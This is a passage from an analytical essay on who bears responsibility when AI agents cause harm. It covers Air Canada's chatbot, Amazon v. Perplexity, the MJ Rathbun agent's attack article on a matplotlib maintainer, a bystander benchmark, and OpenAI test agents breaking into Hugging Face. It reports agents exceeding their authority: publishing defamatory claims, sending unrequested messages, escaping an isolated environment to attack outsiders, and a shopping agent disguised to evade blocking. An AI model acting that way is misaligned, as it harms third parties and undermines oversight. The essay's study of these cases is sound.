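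The directive leaves national contract, consumer and negligence law in place for a customer who has only lost money. Members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Designing an agent for the public

Suppose an airline wants its chatbot to change bookings and pay refunds. A solo architecture would be wrong, because customers can instruct the agent and its mistakes may cost them money. Staff also can't approve every sentence before a customer reads it. The airline needs a layered design in which ordinary software controls access and payments, the model handles the conversation, and people deal with exceptions.

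The agent's tools should run with only the rights of the customer it is serving, as with the accountancy firm's assistant. A logged-in passenger could then use the agent to change only their own bookings, a limit the gym's booking system lacked.

The chatbot's answers should come from the actual policy. Air Canada's chatbot and webpage gave different rules for the same fare, so the airline should store each rule once and have both draw on it. For deadlines, prices and refund conditions, the chatbot should display the stored wording, because a model that paraphrases may drop a condition such as "before you travel". It may still pick the wrong passage, so staff should test it with real customers' questions whenever the policy or the model changes, including whether a passenger can apply for the fare after the flight.

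A notice saying the chatbot may be wrong would be cheaper. It might strengthen the airline's position in some courts, since Rivers did not rule on contract terms. But customers, who know the policy least well, would have to check the chatbot's answers, and Rivers saw no reason they should have to compare one part of a website with another.

The airline should set a refund limit that the model cannot change. Ordinary software should calculate whether a refund is due and how much, so that the agent can report the amount but not increase it, however insistent the customer is. The airline might let the agent pay up to $100 without approval and refer larger refunds to staff. It should also cap the daily total across all customers, because people share tricks that work.

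Limiting the payments an agent can make does not limit what it can promise. Air Canada's chatbot did not need access to any money to mislead Moffatt about a refund. Software should therefore generate each of the agent's offers as a separate message with the amount, the conditions and an expiry date, and should block the agent from agreeing to terms in ordinary conversation. Some careless sentences will still get through. If a customer reasonably relies on one, the airline should expect to pay, because a hidden rule that only formal offers count would put the customer back in Moffatt's position.

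Customers also need a route to a person who can correct a mistake. Moffatt reached Air Canada's staff several times, and one of them acknowledged the error, but the airline still did not pay the refund. Complaint staff should have the authority to honour a wrong answer, up to a set amount, so that the customer does not have to go to a tribunal. The agent should also give every customer a copy of the conversation. Moffatt had taken a screenshot, and without it the tribunal might have had to weigh Moffatt's memory of the chat against the airline's written policy.

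## An agent that shops on someone else's site: Amazon v. Perplexity

Air Canada chose its chatbot and could have switched it off, but a shop has no such control over a customer's agent and may not even know it is there. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over an agent that shopped in Amazon customers' accounts. The dispute led to the first US federal appeals court ruling on whether agents acting for users can lawfully access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

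### How a browsing agent buys

The AI start-up Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) describes how the Assistant handles a request, such as reordering printer ink, from a user who is logged in to Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which analyse it and return an instruction, such as which button to click. The browser carries out the instruction, Amazon sends back a new page, and the cycle repeats. Throughout, Amazon's servers communicate only with the user's browser.

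The agent needs no password of its own because the user has already logged in, and the account may hold a saved card and delivery address. Amazon's login check works as intended, but it can't show whether a person or a program is clicking. The user starts the task, Perplexity's servers direct each step, and a seller's product description can carry a prompt injection. The agent acts on Amazon's site, but Amazon grants none of the agent's permissions.

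A browser normally identifies itself to a website with a short label called a user-agent string. A string specific to the Assistant would have shown Amazon when the agent was shopping and let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to use one. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) treats this choice as the core of the dispute.

### The accusations and the answer

Four days before the lawsuit became public, Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba, sent the company's complaints to Perplexity's chief executive in a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). According to the letter, Perplexity had placed customers' orders through its own Amazon accounts in 2024, which risked making returns difficult. Perplexity then agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had settled terms. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet shopping there while identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon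 put up a technical barrier, which PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* dates to 19 August. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the barrier.

Kaba also argued that the agent might miss the best price or delivery option, and that its vulnerability to prompt injection put customers' data at risk. Amazon had spent money tracing and blocking the agent. These are one side's allegations, but they describe losses to both customers and Amazon.

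Perplexity replied that customers' login details stayed on their own devices, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, which an agent doesn't see. In court, Perplexity compared the Assistant to browser autofill, which fills in a saved address. Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers were giving the navigation instructions, as Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* recounts. The autofill comparison is more useful for deciding whose browser contacted Amazon than for deciding who should pay for a bad choice, because autofill doesn't choose what to buy.

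### From the injunction to the appeal

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. To win under the part of the CFAA it used, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information, and that this caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

An earlier appeals court decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to favour Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held a platform could revoke a third party's access even if users had willingly shared their credentials. On 9 March 2026, a district court in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold before it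 took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit set the order aside because Amazon was unlikely to prove "access". The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. It called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with this tool. Perplexity had received screenshots and sent instructions, but its own servers had never contacted Amazon's. In *Power Ventures*, the judges had focused on authorisation and largely assumed that the company had gained access.

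The court also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for using the Assistant. It reached the same conclusion under the California law. SCC Online reports that the judges found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak, partly because customers who chose to use the Assistant would blame it, rather than Amazon, for a worse shopping experience.

### What remains undecided

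The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including under tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. In a footnote, they preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. They also did not decide who should refund a mistaken purchase.

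The result depended on Comet's design. Ropes & Gray warn that an agent whose company's servers contact the shop directly might be treated differently. Two agents could therefore buy the same ink on the same instruction, but their makers could face different claims because one agent runs on a laptop and the other in a data centre. This is a poor way to decide who pays for a bad purchase, though it may be a sensible reading of a statute about entering computers. The ruling also offers little guidance on agents that no user has sent, such as those that broke into Hugging Face.

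Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. On 10 September, the court refused to disturb its decision, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 December, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that a judge had cut some of the new claims but allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Amazon still has to prove those claims.

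Contract law could give Amazon another route. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn pages was not unauthorised access under the CFAA. Ropes & Gray note that a lower court later found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. Contract claims are harder to bring when only the customer has accepted the terms. Amazon faced that problem in September 2026, when it blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that Amazon's complaints were all about Meta, but the terms it was enforcing were an agreement with the shopper.

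### Whose permission counts

Perplexity's best argument is that the customer could lawfully make every click by hand. The customer owns the money, has an account and chooses the helper. If a shop could make it a hacking offence to access its site with a browser it didn't want, it could also decide which tools people use to compare its prices. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in court, arguing that users operate the tool. Amazon's commercial interests strengthen the argument, because Amazon sells advertising that agents can ignore and develops its own shopping assistants.

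Amazon's best argument is that customers can give away only their own rights. A customer can let an agent spend $50 from their account, but can't accept a security risk on behalf of Amazon, its sellers or other customers. Similarly, the Australian gym member couldn't consent for the stranger whose reservation the assistant cancelled. Amazon told the appeals court that website owners are "entitled, and best positioned" to guard against agents' unintended consequences (quoted in MLex, 2026). An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

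An agent needs the user's permission to spend the user's money, and the platform should be able to set conditions that protect its systems and other customers. Calling every breach of those conditions hacking would give the platform too much power. But a platform can't apply even reasonable conditions to an agent that conceals itself. Perplexity had a practical reason to conceal the Assistant, because Amazon would probably have blocked it if it had been identified. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, doubts that there is an easy answer, because contractual barriers could trip up people doing ordinary tasks, while website operators need some control to keep out attacks.

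### A $180 mistake

Suppose a user tells her agent to buy one ticket to a band's Friday concert for up to $200. The agent uses her saved card to buy a non-refundable $180 ticket for Saturday, when she can't go.

No thief was involved, and the price was within her limit. An article on agent purchases published by Mondaq calls such cases "misauthorized", meaning that the user delegated a task and the agent acted through a genuine system, but the result fell outside what the user meant to allow. According to the article, these disputes are likely to be harder to resolve than ordinary fraud because each party may have a plausible account and only part of the evidence.

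The user loses $180 first. If she resells the ticket for $110, her loss falls to $70. She could ask the merchant for a refund, but it displayed the date, stated the terms and kept a seat for her. If the merchant refunds her and can't resell the seat, it loses the $180.

She might next ask her card issuer, the bank that supplied the card, to reverse the payment. If the reversal succeeds, the merchant again bears the loss, but if the issuer refunds her from its own funds, the issuer bears it. The payment network carries messages between the issuer and the merchant's bank. Its rules can affect which of them pays, but the network would not usually pay for the ticket.

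That leaves the agent company. If it charges her $20 a month, a full refund would equal nine months of her subscription fees. It might refuse because the purchase was under the $200 limit she set.

| Party | Its argument | The record it would need |
|---|---|---|
| User | She asked for Friday | The original instruction, with the date |
| Merchant | It filled a valid order on clear terms | The date and terms it displayed, and the buyer's confirmation |
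| Card issuer | The card was valid and the payment was within its limits | The authority attached to the card, including any spending limit |
| Payment network | The payment followed its rules | The authorisation messages and any proof of authority sent with them |
| Agent company | The user allowed the purchase | The instruction, the agent's permissions and the user's confirmation |

If the user's instruction clearly said Friday and she never confirmed Saturday, the agent company should bear the loss. Its system misread the date, and neither the merchant nor the issuer could have known. The company can also spread the cost across purchases. If one purchase in 500 led to a $180 refund, the average cost would be 36 cents per purchase. The case for a refund is weaker if she asked only for "a ticket", and the merchant should pay if it hid the date or the refund terms. This view is based on who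 could best have prevented the mistake, not on current law. Mondaq suggests that the parties settle who pays by contract before courts or regulators do.

### Controls at the payment

The issuer or another payment service should enforce the $200 limit, because an instruction in the agent's prompt can fail. The limit should also cover the whole task. Under a per-purchase limit alone, an agent that misread an error message and tried five times could buy five $180 tickets and spend $900. A single-use card number capped at $200 would prevent the last four purchases, but the agent could still buy the wrong ticket.

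A signed mandate could carry more of the user's instruction. It is a short record of what the agent may buy, with a digital signature from the user's device that lets others check which key approved the record and whether anyone has changed it since. For the concert, the mandate might allow one Friday ticket, for no more than $200 in total, until midnight. The payment system would refuse a request that broke these conditions, but to catch the wrong day, it would need the concert date from the merchant in a form that software can compare. Most payment limits concern amounts, so a $200 limit would still allow a $180 ticket for the wrong day.

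The agent must not have access to the key that signs the mandate. Otherwise, a malicious product page could cause the agent to write and sign a new one. Even a valid signature proves only that the user's key was used to sign the mandate, and the user may have approved it without reading it.

For a non-refundable purchase, the user should therefore confirm the exact order just before paying. The screen should show the seller, date, total price and refund terms, taken from the merchant's data, not the agent's summary. A second signature could cover these details, giving the merchant and card issuer proof of the order the user saw. To limit approval fatigue, the agent could buy cheap, returnable goods without asking. A hurried buyer may still miss a wrong date on the confirmation screen.

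The agent should also tell the merchant that it is acting for a customer. Meta says that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity", as quoted by Search Engine Journal, so a shop may have no sign that a program chose the order. A merchant that knew could request proof of the mandate, or hold a non-refundable order for a few minutes so that the user could cancel it. A user-agent string alone would be weak evidence, since any program can send a false one. The agent company could instead sign its requests, just as the user's device signs the mandate.

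Merchants could misuse this information by charging agents higher prices or excluding them to protect advertising. Agent companies will be reluctant to disclose their agents as long as disclosure mainly gets them blocked, and merchants will hesitate to trust undisclosed agents. If a merchant agreed to accept disclosed agents with valid mandates, both sides would have a reason to cooperate. The merchant would also have better evidence for keeping the money in the case of the $180 ticket.

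## People who never chose to deal with an agent: the matplotlib maintainer

Unlike the merchant who put the Saturday ticket on sale, Scott Shambaugh had offered nothing to an AI agent or its owner. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language, and he reviews changes that others propose to its code. In February 2026, he rejected a change that an agent had proposed, and the agent published an article attacking his character.

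### A rejected contribution

The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and had an account on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers share their code. According to Willison (2026), it proposed a small speed improvement in response to a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh had found the improvement himself, and he explains in a later post that he spent longer describing and measuring it than he would have needed to write the code, because he wanted a beginner to learn from the task. Matplotlib also required every new contribution to involve a person who understood the changes, since its volunteers were receiving many poor contributions written with coding agents. Shambaugh closed the agent's request.

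The agent replied with a link to an article on its own website, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In about 1,100 words, the agent attributed Shambaugh's decision to insecurity, fear of competition and prejudice against AI. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the agent had searched his past contributions and the wider internet for material, and had presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised, but the article stayed online and the agent went on proposing changes to other projects.

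Matplotlib's access controls worked throughout. The agent could propose code but not add it to the library, and the maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone. The harm came through the agent's website, which matplotlib did not control.

At first, Shambaugh called the attack ineffectual. In his next post, he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its article. His estimate was informal, but it suggests that some readers believed the article when they saw it without the GitHub discussion.

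The news site Ars Technica then harmed Shambaugh a second time by publishing quotations he had never given. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the site withdrew the story because AI had fabricated the quotations. Shambaugh considers the aftermath an example of accountability working. The reporter apologised, the publication admitted the error, and readers knew whom to criticise, whereas nobody had yet taken responsibility for MJ Rathbun.

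### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

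Running the agent on an isolated machine was safer for the operator than Summer Yue's arrangement, because the agent had no personal mailbox to delete. It did not protect Shambaugh, because the machine still had access to GitHub and a public website.

The operator had told the agent to find bugs, propose fixes and blog often about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of messages. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the article or reading it before publication, and says the only guidance they gave after the agent reported the negative reaction was "you should act more professional".

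The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to champion free speech and not to let people or other AI systems intimidate it. Leaking private information and, in cruder words, being obnoxious were prohibited, but everything else was "fair game". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained no order to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

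### How far the agent acted alone

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These figures are his personal judgment, but he sets out the evidence for each.

The agent's GitHub records show activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the article eight hours into that period. It also researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could by hand. The operator's statement was written in a different style, with spelling mistakes and a more rambling argument. This evidence makes it unlikely that a person typed everything, but it doesn't show what the operator had asked for, because a single private message ordering an attack would have left the same public record.

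The operator could have sent such a message at any time, and Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's activity on GitHub. The operator may also have altered or invented the personality file. Even if the file is genuine, it is unclear who wrote it, because OpenClaw's default version invites the agent to revise it. The operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared.

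There were reasons to suspect a hoax. Someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story starting to spread, though Shambaugh thinks opportunists were more likely responsible than the operator. 404 Media points out that people had posed as AI on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and warns against exaggerating what agents do. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* was also sceptical.

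Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference whether the agent acted alone, because an operator who can order such attacks is as worrying as an agent that starts them. That may be true for the person attacked, but the difference matters a great deal when choosing a safeguard. Requiring the operator to approve each post could have stopped the article if the agent acted alone. But an operator who ordered the attack would have approved the post, so only a safeguard controlled by someone else could have helped.

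### What Shambaugh could do about it

The operator was the agent's intended user, but other people on GitHub could also influence it through comments. Shambaugh's rejection prompted the attack, although he had not asked the agent to publish anything. He was the person most affected, but the dispute also took up other maintainers' time, and the article misled some of its readers.

Shambaugh also bore the consequences. He spent hours that day writing a reply, and he is left with any lasting damage to his reputation. None of the accounts mentions compensation. He had no contract with the operator or the model providers, and a law like California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming the AI, does little for a claimant who can't identify whom to sue.

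| Aim | What he could do | What he could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the record | Publish his own account | Reach everyone who had read only the article |
| Find the operator | Appeal publicly for the person to come forward | Trace the agent to its owner |
| Stop the agent | Reject its code and, later, ask the operator to shut it down | Revoke its credentials or its access to models |
| Remove the article | Object in public | Delete or edit the agent's website |
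| Establish what happened | Study its public activity on GitHub | Inspect its private messages and logs |

The maintainer was also unusually well prepared. He recognised the author as an AI agent, understood how OpenClaw worked, and had already removed his personal information from the companies that sell it. Many people would have had to learn and do all this while deciding how to respond.

Volunteers also run the exams that qualify actuaries. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* suggests that the profession would quickly identify and discipline anyone who used agents to complete those exams. A profession knows its members and can punish them. An open-source project, by contrast, accepts proposals from strangers, which is part of its value, and can do little to the people behind them beyond rejecting their work.

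GitHub had more power over the agent than Shambaugh did, because it could presumably have suspended the account the agent used. But Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account because he wanted to preserve a public record. Platforms should be able to freeze an agent's account without destroying the evidence.

### What developers disclose about their agents

Shambaugh's trouble could be blamed on one careless operator if developers usually gave outsiders a way to object. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) searched 63 public documents about agents for ways outsiders could object. Forty-six were research papers, and the other 17 included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

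One coder recorded whether each document described certain functions clearly, partly or not at all. A document that mentioned human review got full credit for a checkpoint only if it explained which actions a person reviewed and when. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, and a feedback form without a documented review process did not count as a clear way to contest an action.

| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible |
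|---|---:|---:|
| Access to tools | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring or traces of actions | 37 | 23 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 |
| Placement of checkpoints | 6 | 40 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 |

Thirty documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect third parties, but only one clearly described how a person could challenge an action. That one was about designing contestable AI in general, not a working agent.

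The audit measures only the controls that the documents disclose. A company may have a complaints team that its engineers never mention in a technical paper. Shi and DiFranzo also deliberately selected documents with enough detail to study (a purposive sample), so their counts cannot be generalized to all agents. They do not report having a second coder check their work.

None of the 46 research papers clearly described a complaints procedure, though they had little reason to. Of the other 17 documents, 11 clearly described tools, but only one described checkpoints, one described a way to contest an action and none described recovery. The gap narrows if partial descriptions count, with 55 of all 63 documents covering tools and 29 covering ways to contest an action. Many writers evidently knew that people might need to object but did not explain how.

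### From permission to contestation

Shi and DiFranzo propose following a single action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. They argue that a list of features can hide gaps between them. For example, an agent may have a checkpoint for deleting files but none for sending messages. The stages are not strictly in chronological order, because a checkpoint must come before the action's consequences to be useful.

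The trouble with MJ Rathbun began with permission, which should establish who authorised an action and how far that authority extends. The operator had authorised the agent to blog about its work, but nobody had decided whether this included writing about a named person who had reviewed that work. The agent's credentials let it publish either kind of post.

The agent published the article and linked to it from matplotlib's discussion. GitHub's public records let Shambaugh reconstruct the timing, but they did not include the operator's private messages or the history of the personality file. He could therefore establish what the agent had done, but not who had told it to do so.

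By the operator's account, there was no checkpoint, because the operator had discouraged the agent from asking about replies and did not see the article before it appeared. Validation means checking a result against evidence that does not come from the agent alone. An editor could have compared the article's claims with the GitHub discussion, but nothing suggests that anyone did.

Recovery was incomplete. The agent posted an apology but did not remove the article, and removal would not have reached people who had already read or copied it. To contest the article, Shambaugh could reply to the agent, but he could not complain to an identified person with the power to correct it. The operator's anonymous statement came too late for that and gave him no way to enforce a request.

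Shi and DiFranzo note that outsiders may need only a record of the action that affected them, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and a way to get it corrected. They do not need the agent's full logs, which might expose other people's data. A notice below the article could have supplied most of what they need by saying that an agent had published it without human review, identifying the post and giving an address for complaints.

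A person should answer complaints sent to that address, because an agent that handles complaints about itself may create another problem. In the Agents of Chaos experiment, the agent Ash responded to one justified complaint by giving in to increasingly extreme demands. The person would also need to be able to remove the post and revoke the agent's credentials.

### The third party in law and computer science

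Shambaugh's difficulty fits a broader criticism in *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) that computer science has given too little attention to third parties and to loyalty. Computer science and agency law both deal with incomplete instructions. In agency law, an agent has implied authority to do some things the principal never spelled out. Computer scientists face a similar problem, which they call value alignment, when they try to make software pursue what people intend.

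The law also covers how the agent affects people outside that relationship. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, a longer article by Desai and Riedl (2026), contrasts this with a standard textbook definition by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They define a rational agent as one that selects the action expected to maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived and already knows.

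If the measure is the number of code changes that projects accept, an insult scores the same as a polite reply that leads to the same number. The insult scores higher if it pressures a maintainer into accepting one more change. Damage to the maintainer counts only if the designer includes it in the measure. MJ Rathbun had no explicit measure of this kind, so the example illustrates the theory but does not explain the attack.

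Agency law also considers whether a third party knows that an agent is acting for someone and who that person is. The standard computer science model leaves out both considerations, according to a comparison in an earlier version of *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025). Shambaugh knew that he was dealing with an agent but not whose it was. Knowing that it was an agent helped him interpret the article, but he couldn't hold anyone responsible without knowing who was behind it.

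Desai and Riedl do not want the law to treat software as a legal agent. They use agency law to identify harms, and look for technical ways to avoid them. One is the application programming interface, or API, through which one program accepts only certain requests from another. They also propose extending value alignment to cover loyalty and conflicts of interest, and giving users explanations that help them prevent or correct an agent's actions.

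An API can limit an agent's power over someone else's system. GitHub's permissions, for example, kept MJ Rathbun from changing matplotlib. Such limits are less useful when the agent can publish on its own site. Making an agent more loyal to its operator would not necessarily help outsiders either, because it could attack a maintainer out of that loyalty.

In agency law, the third party is often someone making a deal with the agent, and Desai and Riedl emphasise the need to protect people in contracts. Shambaugh was not making a deal, so he would need defamation law or another rule about harm between strangers, and the name of someone to sue.

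The charge of neglecting people who never chose to deal with an agent should not apply to all of computer science. Desai and Riedl themselves say that other parts of the field can fill some of the gaps in its theory of agents. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2016 on "negative side effects", the damage an agent does to things not mentioned in its task. The paper's experiment also includes some of these people.

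### A test that includes bystanders

Olieslagers and colleagues at Wajo AI built a simulated world to test the company's personal assistant, Fo. The simulated businesses and people had websites, inboxes and phone lines. A friend, landlord or vendor could write to the assistant, copy in other people and ask it for things. A simulated user answered the assistant's questions but didn't volunteer information.

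The 60 trust tasks contained traps. In some, the user hinted at contacting someone but did not authorise it, for example by saying "see what Dana thinks" about an unfinished draft. In others, the assistant could reveal a private detail in a thread that other people read. Each trap had matching control tasks in which the assistant should act, so an assistant could not score well by refusing everything. The researchers also set 104 errands to measure how much useful work each system completed, and ran every task three times.

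| System | Trap runs without a violation | Control runs passed | Errand runs completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 59% | 95% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 94% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75% | 94% | 64% |
| OpenClaw | 74% | 92% | 42% |
| Fo without guardrails | 88% | 93% | 70% |
| Fo | 94% | 91% | 71% |

The three models at the top had the same tools as Fo but only basic instructions. Fo's guardrails are checks that can hold or change a message before it is sent. The assistant attempted much the same unrequested emails with or without them, including one to a landlord the user was only complaining about, but with the guardrails, the system held the message and asked the user. On the privacy tasks, the assistant still wrote a relative's diagnosis into messages, and the guardrail usually removed it.

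This is good evidence for putting the control at the point where the message is sent, but it also shows the drawbacks. Fo needed 0.82 replies from the user per trust run, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 for the basic models. In most of the messages that the privacy guardrail changed, it removed a detail the user had asked the assistant to share. No guardrail covered accepting meetings, and Fo committed the user to them as readily as the version without guardrails did.

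Wajo tested its own product in a world it had built, so an independent test could produce different results. OpenClaw also had fewer tools than Fo, which makes the comparison a poor guide to each system's underlying judgement.

A bigger limitation for bystanders is that the study counts trust as kept when nothing happens that the user did not agree to. A relative benefits if the user wants the diagnosis kept private, but not if the user carelessly approves sharing it. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to blog and respond without asking, so the article might not have counted as a violation. A test for bystanders would also have to measure the effect on them, regardless of what the user had approved.

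### Rules for channels

Operators can reasonably object that they cannot list everyone an agent might reach. MJ Rathbun's operator could not have predicted that Shambaugh would review that request, let alone who would read about him. A list of names would be out of date as soon as the agent opened another website. The EU's AI Act will require some operators to list the categories of people affected, but a category such as "maintainers" would not have shown what the agent could do to them.

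The operator can list the ways the agent can affect people, because each one needs a tool or credential. For MJ Rathbun, these included code proposals, comments and the website. The operator could have required review before the agent published claims about individuals, even without knowing Shambaugh's name.

The agent could publish routine notes about its code, while an ordinary software filter holds any post that names a person until someone has checked the facts. The filter will miss some indirect references to people, so an operator who can't test it should hold every post for review. Each published page should identify the agent, include a contact address and keep its earlier versions available in case of a dispute.

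The operator can let the agent message a fixed set of recipients and require approval for anyone else. The agent should tell recipients that it is acting on someone's behalf, as it should tell a merchant, and it should stop messaging anyone who asks it to.

Shared records need a different rule because the person affected may never receive a message. A workplace agent could change its own user's tasks freely but ask a colleague before changing the colleague's. Each edit should preserve the earlier version and notify the people it affects. Under a rule like this, the assistant would have needed the Australian gym member's consent before cancelling the reservation, and the member would have learned of the cancellation in time to object.

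Channel rules can still fail. A code comment can carry the same accusation as a blog post, and an agent with an unrestricted shell may find a way to publish that its operator forgot to list. So the operator should block every outgoing connection that isn't listed. This makes the agent less useful, particularly for open-ended research, but an operator who doesn't know where an agent can publish can't credibly promise to protect the people it might harm.

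The rules also depend on an operator willing to apply them. Shambaugh wants AI agents to be identifiable, their operators to be traceable and liable, and platforms to be required to enforce this. Publishing every operator's name would endanger people with good reasons to remain anonymous. A platform could instead keep a verified contact address for each operator, forward complaints, and suspend the agent if the operator doesn't respond. Some operators would avoid this by registering their agents as people, so it would work best in cases like MJ Rathbun's, where the operator described being careless and little was done to hide that the account belonged to an agent.

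## Agents in training that reached outsiders: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents away from everyone else's systems, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator had deliberately given that agent a public website.

### A test with no outside users

OpenAI supplied the models, set the tasks and ran the agents, so it was the provider, the operator and the only intended user. It ran them in a testing environment that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls "purportedly isolated". If the agents had stayed inside it, they could have damaged only OpenAI's test machines, and OpenAI would have borne the loss.

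The belief that the agents could affect nobody else therefore depended entirely on the environment. According to Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had asked them to pursue "advanced exploitation". That is reasonable in a closed test of hacking ability, but it made any gap in the isolation far more dangerous to outsiders.

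METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, later investigated the attack. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of its findings, more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them carried out the attack. No outside person instructed the agents, but they could influence one another, so in the security sense they were one another's users.

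OpenAI (2026) called the test a model evaluation, but Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation described a reinforcement-learning run between May and July. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model towards those that scored well.

The cause is also in dispute. OpenAI blames "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", in a statement quoted in Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs) reports that some security researchers blame people for misconfiguring the test environment. Both may be right, since a model can exploit a mistake that people made in the environment. A developer who fixed only the training or only the environment would still face the risk from the other.

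### Six weeks of disclosure

OpenAI later dated the attack to 11–13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not yet know whether the intrusion had affected customers or partners. It had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

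OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that the agents were its own. Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, including findings about customer content, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Fortune (2026) describes a 23-page report from Hugging Face and an update of seven bullet points in which OpenAI promised more "in the coming weeks". OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation came out on 26 August.

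Outsiders waited eight days after the attack to learn whose agents were responsible, two weeks for findings about customers' content, and just over six weeks for the operator's full account. The first notice was incomplete, but Dubach thinks it expressed the right amount of certainty for that stage. He also warns against reading too much into later reassurances, because some data may have left even if the logs that investigators reviewed show no bulk copying.

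Hugging Face did much of the repair work. Its staff detected the intrusion and analysed it largely with their own AI tools. Jacobs reports that commercial AI tools had refused to process the attack code because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines to review more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help establish what the agents had done on both companies' networks and to other third parties.

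### Who has paid

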